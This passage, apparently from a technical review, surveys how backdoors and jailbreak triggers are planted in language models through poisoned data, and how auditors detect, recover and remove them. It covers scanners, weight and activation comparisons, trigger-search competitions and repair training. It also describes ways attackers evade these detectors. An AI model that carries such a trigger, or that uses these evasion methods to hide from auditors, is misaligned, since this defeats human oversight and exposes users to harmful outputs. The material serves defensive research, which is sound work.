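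Clean data can even make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts had other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

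With only the poisoned lists, the model can't tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. The ordinary lists show that it doesn't go with the task. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants describe how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't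 evidence for the model.

A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. It is safer to test the batch mixed with the data it will accompany in the real run. Clarke and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they removed the names from all the prompts. They suggest that, before mixing datasets, developers remove templates and tags that mark text as coming from one source, but they have not tested this as a defence. So far the evidence comes from small models and concerns traits other than a loss of refusals.

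### Fine-tuning data is small enough to inspect

Searching the data is much more practical after pre-training. The OLMo model with 3.1 billion pre-training documents had only 1.7 million post-training ones. The earlier example's filter, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 1,700 of them. If there were also 250 planted examples, about one in eight flagged documents would be planted, and one person could read all the flagged documents within a week. With only 50 planted examples, the share would fall to about one in 35, which is still manageable.

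These later stages are also where researchers have managed to plant working jailbreak triggers. A developer usually knows who supplied each part of the data, and can check whether one contributor's examples share an unusual phrase or whether their safety labels often disagree with everyone else's. If the developer already suspects a phrase, they can find every example that contains it in moments. Retraining without those examples, to confirm that they caused the effect, also takes far less compute than it would for pre-training data.

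## Scanning a model for a backdoor of unknown kind

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model usually gets its parameters but not its training data, so they can't search the data for poisoned examples. If they also don't know the trigger or its effect, trying every phrase is impractical, and a scanner needs some way to narrow the search. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

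### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidate phrases

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. A model with a backdoor will often reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps and only has to run the model, not train it.

The scanner first gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to generate one that resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words, so that the texts vary. In tests on Phi-4-mini models with a planted trigger, 54% of the texts contained that trigger, compared with 95% for Phi-4-reasoning models.

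In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups texts that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It carries forward only the fragments from the largest group.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it. A low score means the candidate behaves like a trigger. The score, or loss, combines three signals.

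One signal is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed mostly ignored them. Suppose the candidate takes up the first X of N tokens, and Aᵢⱼ is the average attention that token i pays to token j. The attention loss is

L_attn = (1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

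where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. It is low when the prompt ignores the candidate.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that makes the model write a fixed sentence removes nearly all uncertainty. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution at step t of a reply and H is its entropy, then over S steps

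L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties.

The penalties count against candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also produce low entropy.

The third signal is how much the reply changes. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable the same tokens are when the candidate is present:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

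where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The more the candidate disrupts the usual reply, the lower this term falls. The total, averaged over the prompts, is

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when it produced insecure code. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's effect, but an auditor without that knowledge would not know which weights to choose.

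The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss, again using a test that depends on the effect. When the effect is a fixed sentence, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. When the effect is insecure code, the scanner runs a program that looks for security flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code. A candidate that contains only part of the trigger can also meet these thresholds.

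### What the scanner found

On the fixed-sentence task, the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 poisoned models. In three of the five failures, a piece of the planted sentence scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments the second step selected.

The scanner flagged five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, a similar rate but based on much weaker evidence. In one of the five, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so it may have activated the backdoor in some other way. But some code fragments might have the same effect on a clean model, and the researchers did not run this test on clean models.

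The scanner probably found triggers more easily because they were so common in the training data. For the models that the researchers poisoned themselves, about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model is less likely to recite a trigger that appeared in only a few dozen of 100,000 examples, although a few dozen can be enough to remove refusals.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test. With so few models, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to different questions unusually alike.

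The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when scanning a public collection of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner finds 88% of the backdoored models, as in the fixed-sentence test. Scanning 100,000 models would then produce the following alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
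| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without an alarm. An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the auditor already has some reason to suspect the model. If the auditor initially thought a model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, an alarm from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise that to about 91%. Each alarm also comes with a phrase that the auditor can try on new prompts.

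### Why lost refusals are harder to find

A backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence is the easiest kind to detect, because the reply is the same whatever the user asks. A working jailbreak trigger leads to a different reply for each request, which makes every part of the scanner less effective.

The scanner uses ordinary prompts, which the model would answer anyway, so a jailbreak trigger has no refusal to switch off. An auditor could use harmful prompts instead, but the trigger might then raise the entropy of the output rather than lower it, because refusals tend to be short and formulaic. The attention signal would probably also be weaker, because the model has to attend to the request to answer it. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a fainter attention pattern with insecure code, where the reply also depends on the request. They suggest that others could design final tests for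 other behaviours, but give none for refusals.

The first step may also fail. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a simplified version of it on a model they had trained to comply with harmful requests after a rare word. They sampled 2,000 texts from this model and ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how much more often each appeared than in texts from the original model. The trigger ranked below 71,600th. But the simplified version seems to be less sensitive than Microsoft's scanner, because it ranked the trigger from the fixed-sentence task only 2,950th, and the scanner usually finds that trigger.

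### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

The scanner *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) depends even more on a fixed output, because it searches for the planted reply rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to write one particular sentence, then supplying the first word of that sentence should make the rest likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to about 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation becomes highly probable after all of them. A clean model's continuations should differ from prompt to prompt.

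This makes the search manageable, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token sentences but only 32,000 first tokens to try. BAIT also works without access to the model's parameters, as long as the auditor can see the probabilities of possible next tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the older methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. It often returned ordinary sentences that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious. Their detection rates for BAIT range from 43% to 92%, but some of these figures are impossible for the number of models listed (no count out of 12 gives 92.3%), so the comparison is only approximate.

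BAIT also came first, with a perfect score, in a competition round run by the US government's TrojAI programme. Yet Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call large language models an unsolved problem in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Both can be true because BAIT mainly covers backdoors that produce a single fixed reply, while triggers can also be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and their effects can vary.

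TrojAI compared two approaches over several years. Analysing a model's weights was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Working backwards from the model to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, though it required far more computation. Reese and colleagues also found that models often develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. Finding a phrase that works as a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model.

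### When the trigger is a topic

A scanner that looks for recurring fragments relies on the trigger having fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user words it. They sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

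This test used plain sampling, not Microsoft's full scanner, which uses a special opening and many more settings. Only about 5% of the examples were poisoned, so the topic trigger also may not fully explain the poor result. Still, a trigger with no fixed wording leaves few repeated fragments for the second step to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. The auditor takes a trusted model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If hˢ and hʳ are the activations of the suspect and the trusted model at a given layer, the training minimises the sum over layers of ‖hʳ − hˢ‖². The ordinary prompts almost never involve the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and scores each prompt x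 by how far they still disagree:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hʳ(x), hˢ(x))),

where the sum is over layers and the cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction.

The new prompts don't have to contain the trigger if they are close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts did not express the obsession that sets off the backdoor. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and an auditor with no idea of the topic might not have a suitable group. The result is also only a ranking, so some group will come first even for a clean model.

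Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two of the jailbreak models that SPY Lab had released. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top for both, which suggested that something had changed the models' refusals. But they compared these models with Llama 2's official chat model, which had been trained separately. Separately trained models would handle harmful requests differently even without tampering, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish that difference from one caused by tampering.

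The ranking didn't reveal the trigger, because an arbitrary string has no related topics to lead an auditor to it. When the researchers put the real trigger in the prompts, though, the scores rose to 65 and 95 standard deviations above the benign average, compared with 8 and 6 for near misses. The method may be more useful for checking a suspected phrase than for finding an unknown one.

An attacker who knows about the method could try to train the disagreement away. In the Harry Potter model, every attempt also damaged the backdoor, which then worked at most 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues have tested this on only that backdoor.

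### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the auditor can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

One way is to run both versions on ordinary text and list the words that the suspect has become more likely to write. Another is to break up the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, into simple parts:

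ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the matrix responds to, uᵢ is what it then adds to the model's activations, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. Translating the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ into words gives a list of what the fine-tuning taught the model to express.

For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, the output comparison and the best weight comparison both rank a whale-related word first. An attacker who prepares for either method can make it fail. One change to the training pushed the highest-ranked whale-related word down to 8,582nd in the output comparison, though the weight comparison still ranked one first. Two other changes pushed it down to 101st and 261st in the weight comparison but left it first in the output comparison. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using one output comparison and one weight comparison.

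A backdoor that removes refusals has no telltale word like "whale". The researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the weight comparison ranked some of them highly. But it also ranked such words highly for a control model trained to refuse all the same prompts, including those with the trigger. When the researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes only a limited change to the weights, no method distinguished the backdoored model from the control. The refusal words show that fine-tuning affected refusals, but ordinary safety training affects them too.

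The same researchers had more success when they looked for the trigger itself. They ranked tokens by how strongly they matched what the changed layers had learned to respond to, and a piece of the jailbreak trigger came first with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It also ranked high for the control model, which had learned to recognize the word too. The ranking therefore supplies candidates, which the auditor still has to test on harmful requests. The method might work less well on a realistic attack, since half of the fine-tuning examples for this backdoor contained the trigger.

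### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

Khilar takes this idea further and never runs the suspect model. For each token k, the method takes the representation xₖ that a layer would receive in the trusted original model, and calculates how strongly the change in the weights acts on it. This strength, σ(k), is the average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖ over the relevant matrices in a layer. The raw numbers are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token with its results in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

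z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in the clean models. The token with the highest z in any of the early layers is the answer, leaving aside punctuation and very short fragments.

The top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But these models shared only six trigger designs, and all had fewer than half a billion parameters and used the same artificial task about capital cities. TrojAI's experience suggests that success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

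The method found the trigger in none of 16 models when the attacker had adapted to it. In eight of them, evading the method did not weaken the backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The first version flagged two of six clean models because their training settings differed from those of the comparison models. A corrected version flagged none of the six, but with so few models tested, the true rate could still be as high as 39%.

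### What each method requires

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does the suspect model have to run? | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files and a test suited to the backdoor's effect | Yes | Candidate trigger phrases |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | Yes | The planted reply |
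| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The model's files, a trusted model that the auditor can train, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad test set | Yes | A ranking of suspicious topics |
| Comparison with the original model (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both models' files, or only their next-token scores for the output comparison | Only for some versions | Words linked to the behaviour or the trigger |
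| Weights alone (Khilar) | Both models' files and about six clean fine-tuned versions of the original | No | One token of the trigger |

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original is the most promising way to start looking for a suspected jailbreak trigger, because it put part of such a trigger at the top of the list without any knowledge of the phrase. The comparison depends on the original being clean, because if someone planted the trigger during pre-training, both versions may contain it, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence. In that case, activation matching can use a trusted model from another family, although the signal was much weaker when Haselhorst and colleagues tried this.

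## Searching for the phrase that removes refusals

An auditor who suspects a jailbreak trigger, rather than a backdoor of unknown kind, knows what effect to look for. They can add each candidate phrase to a set of harmful requests, count how many the model answers, and keep the phrases that get the most answers. The search is difficult because there are far too many phrases to try, and many of the phrases that work were not planted by poisoned data.

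### The number of possible phrases

Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token phrases. Testing a million of them per second would take about a billion years. But testing each token alone on 150 harmful requests takes 4.8 million replies, which a well-equipped auditor can generate.

An auditor can search for longer phrases if part of the trigger has part of its effect. If each correct token measurably raised the success rate, the auditor could find a five-token trigger one token at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 trials. Fragments of many triggers do work, but an attacker can train the model to ignore them, and then a phrase with four of the five tokens correct has no more effect than a random one. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites one attack that suppresses near variants of the trigger in this way, and another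 that makes the trigger harder to reconstruct from gradients while leaving it almost as effective.

### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find jailbreak triggers in five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers had planted a different trigger in each model at a poisoning rate of 25%, five times the rate SPY Lab had found sufficient. Each of the 12 valid entries contained one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test prompts and scored the replies with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

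| Model | No phrase | Planted phrase | Winning team (TML) | Second place (Krystof Mitka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

The winning total was close to the planted phrases' total, but the contestants recovered only one phrase exactly. Mitka found the trigger for model 4, an English sentence about apple juice written without spaces, and a phrase that differed from the trigger for model 5 by one exclamation mark.

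Both top entries relied on having five models built from the same original. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. Training on a frequent trigger should move the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. TML compared each model with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens. With 62 tokens, there are about 900 million possible five-token phrases, few enough for a search that swaps one token at a time.

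Mitka used similar comparisons and some guesswork. For model 5, only four word pieces stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka filled in the missing pieces of a sentence about global warming.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that auditors rarely have several sibling models with different triggers. The comparison also requires that training changed the embeddings, and Khilar points out that the signal is exactly zero if they stay frozen during fine-tuning. The third-placed team searched without comparing sibling models, by mutating and recombining candidate strings and keeping those that made harmful replies more likely. It scored −20.4 in total, and its string for model 5 barely changed the replies.

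On model 4, TML's string drew more harmful replies than the planted phrase, though the two had no token in common. An auditor who picked the string with the best score would have chosen TML's string over the real trigger. TML had found it by a different method, using gradients to make the model's usual refusal message less likely. That method does not favour a planted phrase over any other string that stops refusals.

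### Why a vocabulary scan finds so many working strings

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a much larger test, *ToxScreen*. They released about 800 backdoored models built on six base models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean control for each configuration. They assume an auditor who has the suspect model's weights and knows the attack's aim, such as removing refusals, making replies negative in tone or labelling dangerous requests as safe. The auditor has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

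The jailbreak backdoors vary in quality. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the strongest one on each base model answered.

| Base model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

The Qwen trigger has almost no effect, and an ordinary safety test would catch the Gemma model even if the test didn't include the trigger. The OLMo model is closest to the case that worries auditors, since it refuses nearly everything until the trigger appears.

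The simplest search in the benchmark scans single tokens. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried every candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers put the trigger on the list, this measures whether an auditor would recognise it among other candidates. That is a fair test for a one-token trigger, which a scan of the full vocabulary would include anyway, but an auditor would have to think of a longer trigger before testing it.

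Many tokens besides the planted trigger also worked. On a Llama-3.1-8B model with a jailbreak trigger, the median random candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. The planted trigger still ranked first on that model, at 97%, but it ranked 345th on Qwen3-4B. On a Qwen model trained to mislabel dangerous requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random candidates had the same effect.

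Poisoning is the most likely reason that tokens other than the trigger also remove refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can weaken refusals in general, as well as tie compliance to one phrase, and a model with weak refusals may comply when almost any odd string is added to the prompt. Some of the other tokens may also activate the backdoor, because models often respond to inputs that only resemble their trigger. Even clean models have strings that defeat their refusals, though no candidate stood out in the same way in the clean controls.

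Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with so many working strings is suspicious even if the auditor can't tell which one someone planted. This is a reasonable warning sign but weak evidence of an attack, because careless fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals. They also suggest looking for a shift in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But measuring a shift requires a clean version of the model, which their auditor doesn't have.

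### Prompt search and the curvature score

Prompt search builds a string instead of ranking a list. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. In a LessWrong post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report testing GCG and a variant that lowers the model's activation along the refusal direction. Both recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, though the variant found more effective jailbreaks.

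One would expect this if many strings work. Suppose 1,000 strings, including the planted one, defeat a model's refusals equally well, and the search is equally likely to end at any of them. It would return the planted string once in 1,000 runs on average. Making the search better at defeating refusals wouldn't help it find the planted string, because the other 999 defeat them just as well.

The researchers needed a measurement that would distinguish the planted trigger from ordinary jailbreaks. They expected a jailbreak only to lower the refusal reading, but a trigger to route the computation around the weights that normally produce refusals. Similarly, a burglar can keep an alarm silent by moving too slowly to set it off or by cutting its wire, but pressing the alarm's test button would reveal the cut wire.

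The mathematical test button is a second derivative. Write B(θ, x) for the refusal reading, which depends on the model's parameters θ and the input x. The first derivative ∂B/∂θ gives the sensitivity of the reading to a small change in each parameter. Differentiating again, this time by the input, gives

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how those sensitivities change when the input changes slightly. Second derivatives measure curvature, hence the name of the score. M is an enormous table of numbers, so Hughes and colleagues summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that M can stretch any input change of a given size. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate c:

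ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A ratio near 1 means the refusal reading depends on the weights and the input about as much as before. A low ratio suggests the candidate phrase has disconnected the refusal mechanism.

According to the LessWrong post, combining this score with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with GCG's 0% somewhat overstates the score's advantage, because a scan only has to rank candidates, while GCG has to construct a string from the whole vocabulary. The plain token scan, which used no curvature, ranked the trigger first in half of its settings, although that figure and the 42% may not cover the same models.

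The score therefore seems more useful for filtering candidates than for finding them. Among candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so neither value is settled.

A simpler internal check, comparing the length of the refusal direction in each layer, failed because the length was nearly the same in most backdoored models as in clean ones. The trigger can change how a model uses this direction on particular inputs without changing the direction much overall.

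An attacker may also try to hide the changes. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of the original model. This training mostly disabled the jailbreak triggers, whose average success rate fell from about 39% to about 9%, but it left intact many of the backdoors that change a reply's tone.

### Does the auditor need the planted phrase?

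Some researchers argue that defenders do not need to recover the exact trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that altered images could activate backdoors in image classifiers without containing the original trigger, and concluded that a defender needs only an input that activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise say that part of a trigger is often enough to expose a compromised model. Khilar calls the result of such a search a "trigger-equivalent token", since training on one phrase may make close variants work too.

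This argument has a gap for jailbreak triggers, because a string that makes a model answer harmful requests may be an ordinary jailbreak, whereas one that makes it print a bizarre fixed sentence is hard to explain without a backdoor. Before counting a jailbreak string as a recovered trigger, an auditor needs evidence that it works through the backdoor. The curvature score is one attempt to provide that evidence. If the auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspect training, running the string on that copy is a more direct check.

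An auditor can decide against deploying a model after finding a short string that unlocks most harmful requests, whatever the cause. But the auditor needs the planted phrase, or something close to it, to accuse a supplier of poisoning or to find the poisoned examples in the training data.

### Does the auditor need to know the attack's aim?

Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing what it is meant to do. One reason is that models have many harmless conditional behaviours. An instruction to reply in Spanish changes a model's output much as a trigger would, so a search for any conditional behaviour would produce too many false alarms. The other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues, by contrast, that practical detection must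 assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour.

The second reason is overstated, because a backdoor that doesn't show in a model's ordinary replies can still leave traces that scanners look for, such as memorised text, changed weights and unusual activations.

The first reason is stronger, because reaching a verdict usually still requires knowing what the backdoor is meant to do. Microsoft's own scanner, for example, needs a final test suited to the backdoor's effect. Someone has to decide which changes in behaviour count as harmful.

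Assuming that a trigger removes refusals can also mislead a search. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with hidden triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants had the full weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. One official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical grid game, and the model responded by working out the next board. The firm's list of false positives included jailbreak-like replies, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. A contestant looking only for lost refusals could have stopped after finding such replies and missed the official trigger.

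An auditor who suspects a jailbreak trigger can combine the two approaches by listing candidate phrases with a method that doesn't assume what the trigger is for, then testing them with harmful requests. The top two teams in 2024 did roughly this.

There may be backdoors that no method of this kind can find. In work summarised by Khilar, Goldwasser and colleagues proved for certain simple networks, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor no efficient auditor could detect from the parameters. Since recovering a working trigger would reveal the backdoor, the proof rules out recovery as well. But it assumes that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data relies on the model learning the trigger from examples, which probably leaves more for an auditor to detect.

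### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger can be an idea instead of a fixed string, such as any mention of a certain person, so there may be no single phrase to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to drop its refusals after various references to Joe Biden, and the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama then also removed refusals up to 97% of the time. These names also lowered the curvature ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent American politician", so an auditor could find the backdoor by trying a list of famous names.

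Haselhorst and colleagues saw a similar spread in a model's activations. One model they tested stops refusing when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests in an archaic voice scored about six standard deviations above average, even though they did not trigger the backdoor. Another model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to have a federal job and asked for a view on policy. Prompts related to either half of that condition scored about three standard deviations above average.

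In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the idea that sets it off. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed reply whenever a topic came up. One model, for example, announced that it didn't like fruit whenever a prompt concerned fruit. The method searches for something to add to the model's activations on unrelated prompts that would produce the same reply. A sparse autoencoder supplies the building blocks, a large collection of features with labels such as "astrological signs". If v lists how much of each feature to add, D turns that list into a change in activations, and CE is the loss on the planted reply, the method minimises

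CE(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁.

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the total amount added, so the search tends to select only a few features. The auditor then reads those features' labels.

The method recovered the topic in all three of these toy models, including one whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports. In one blind test, Hua built a model and told Qin only its fixed reply. The search produced a short list of mostly irrelevant features, but it included astrology and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. In a comment on *Discovering backdoor triggers*, the LessWrong version of the write-up, one of the researchers says that getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

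The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the banana warning. The search found changes that produced the warning, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The trained search did not find it. A simpler gradient method found one Mars-related feature among otherwise unrelated features, in one of the three layers they tried.

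Qin and colleagues consider the successes weak evidence because each toy model gave a fixed reply related to its trigger. They also describe another model in which complaints about a stressful finance job set off the planted behaviour, though these were not the intended trigger. So even when the trigger is a meaning rather than an exact phrase, an input that works may not reveal what the attacker intended.

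A jailbreak trigger doesn't produce a fixed reply for the method to target, so Qin and colleagues suggest targeting an internal signal such as the refusal direction. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi had already traced which earlier features feed into that direction. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. The same analysis could be run in reverse to look for ideas that lower the refusal signal, but it would probably also turn up fiction and role-play, which weaken refusals in unpoisoned models too.

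## Removing a trigger and checking that it is gone

The best way to remove a jailbreak trigger depends on what the defender has. If they have the poisoned examples and a copy of the model from before the poisoning, they can retrain that copy without those examples. If they have only the trigger phrase, they can train the model to refuse when the phrase appears. If they have neither the examples nor the phrase, they need a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger.

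### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

If the developer has a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) from before the model was trained on the poisoned data, they can delete the poisoned examples and repeat the training from that point. This takes little compute for a small fine-tuning run. If the poison entered during pre-training, the developer has to repeat part of pre-training, which is the stage that uses the most compute, and all the post-training that follows.

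The main risk is an incomplete search for the poisoned examples. Suppose someone planted 50 of them in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments predicts an attack success rate of about 11% if the search misses 10 of them, and 55% if it misses 20. The checkpoint may also be poisoned if the same source supplied data to an earlier stage.

### Training the model to refuse after a known phrase

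Sometimes the only evidence is one prompt that got a harmful answer. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from such a report and first work out which words in the prompt caused the answer. For each token i, they calculate

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖,

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and L is low when the model finds the reported answer likely. A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the answer. An automatic grouping step then splits the tokens into high and low scorers, and the high scorers become the suspected trigger. In tests, this caught about nine in ten of the real trigger's tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger.

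The repair uses 150 harmful and 150 harmless requests. The model learns to refuse the harmful ones both with and without the suspected trigger, which appears at varying positions. Two other terms in the training objective penalise changes to the model's word probabilities, one on harmless requests and the other on harmful requests without the trigger.

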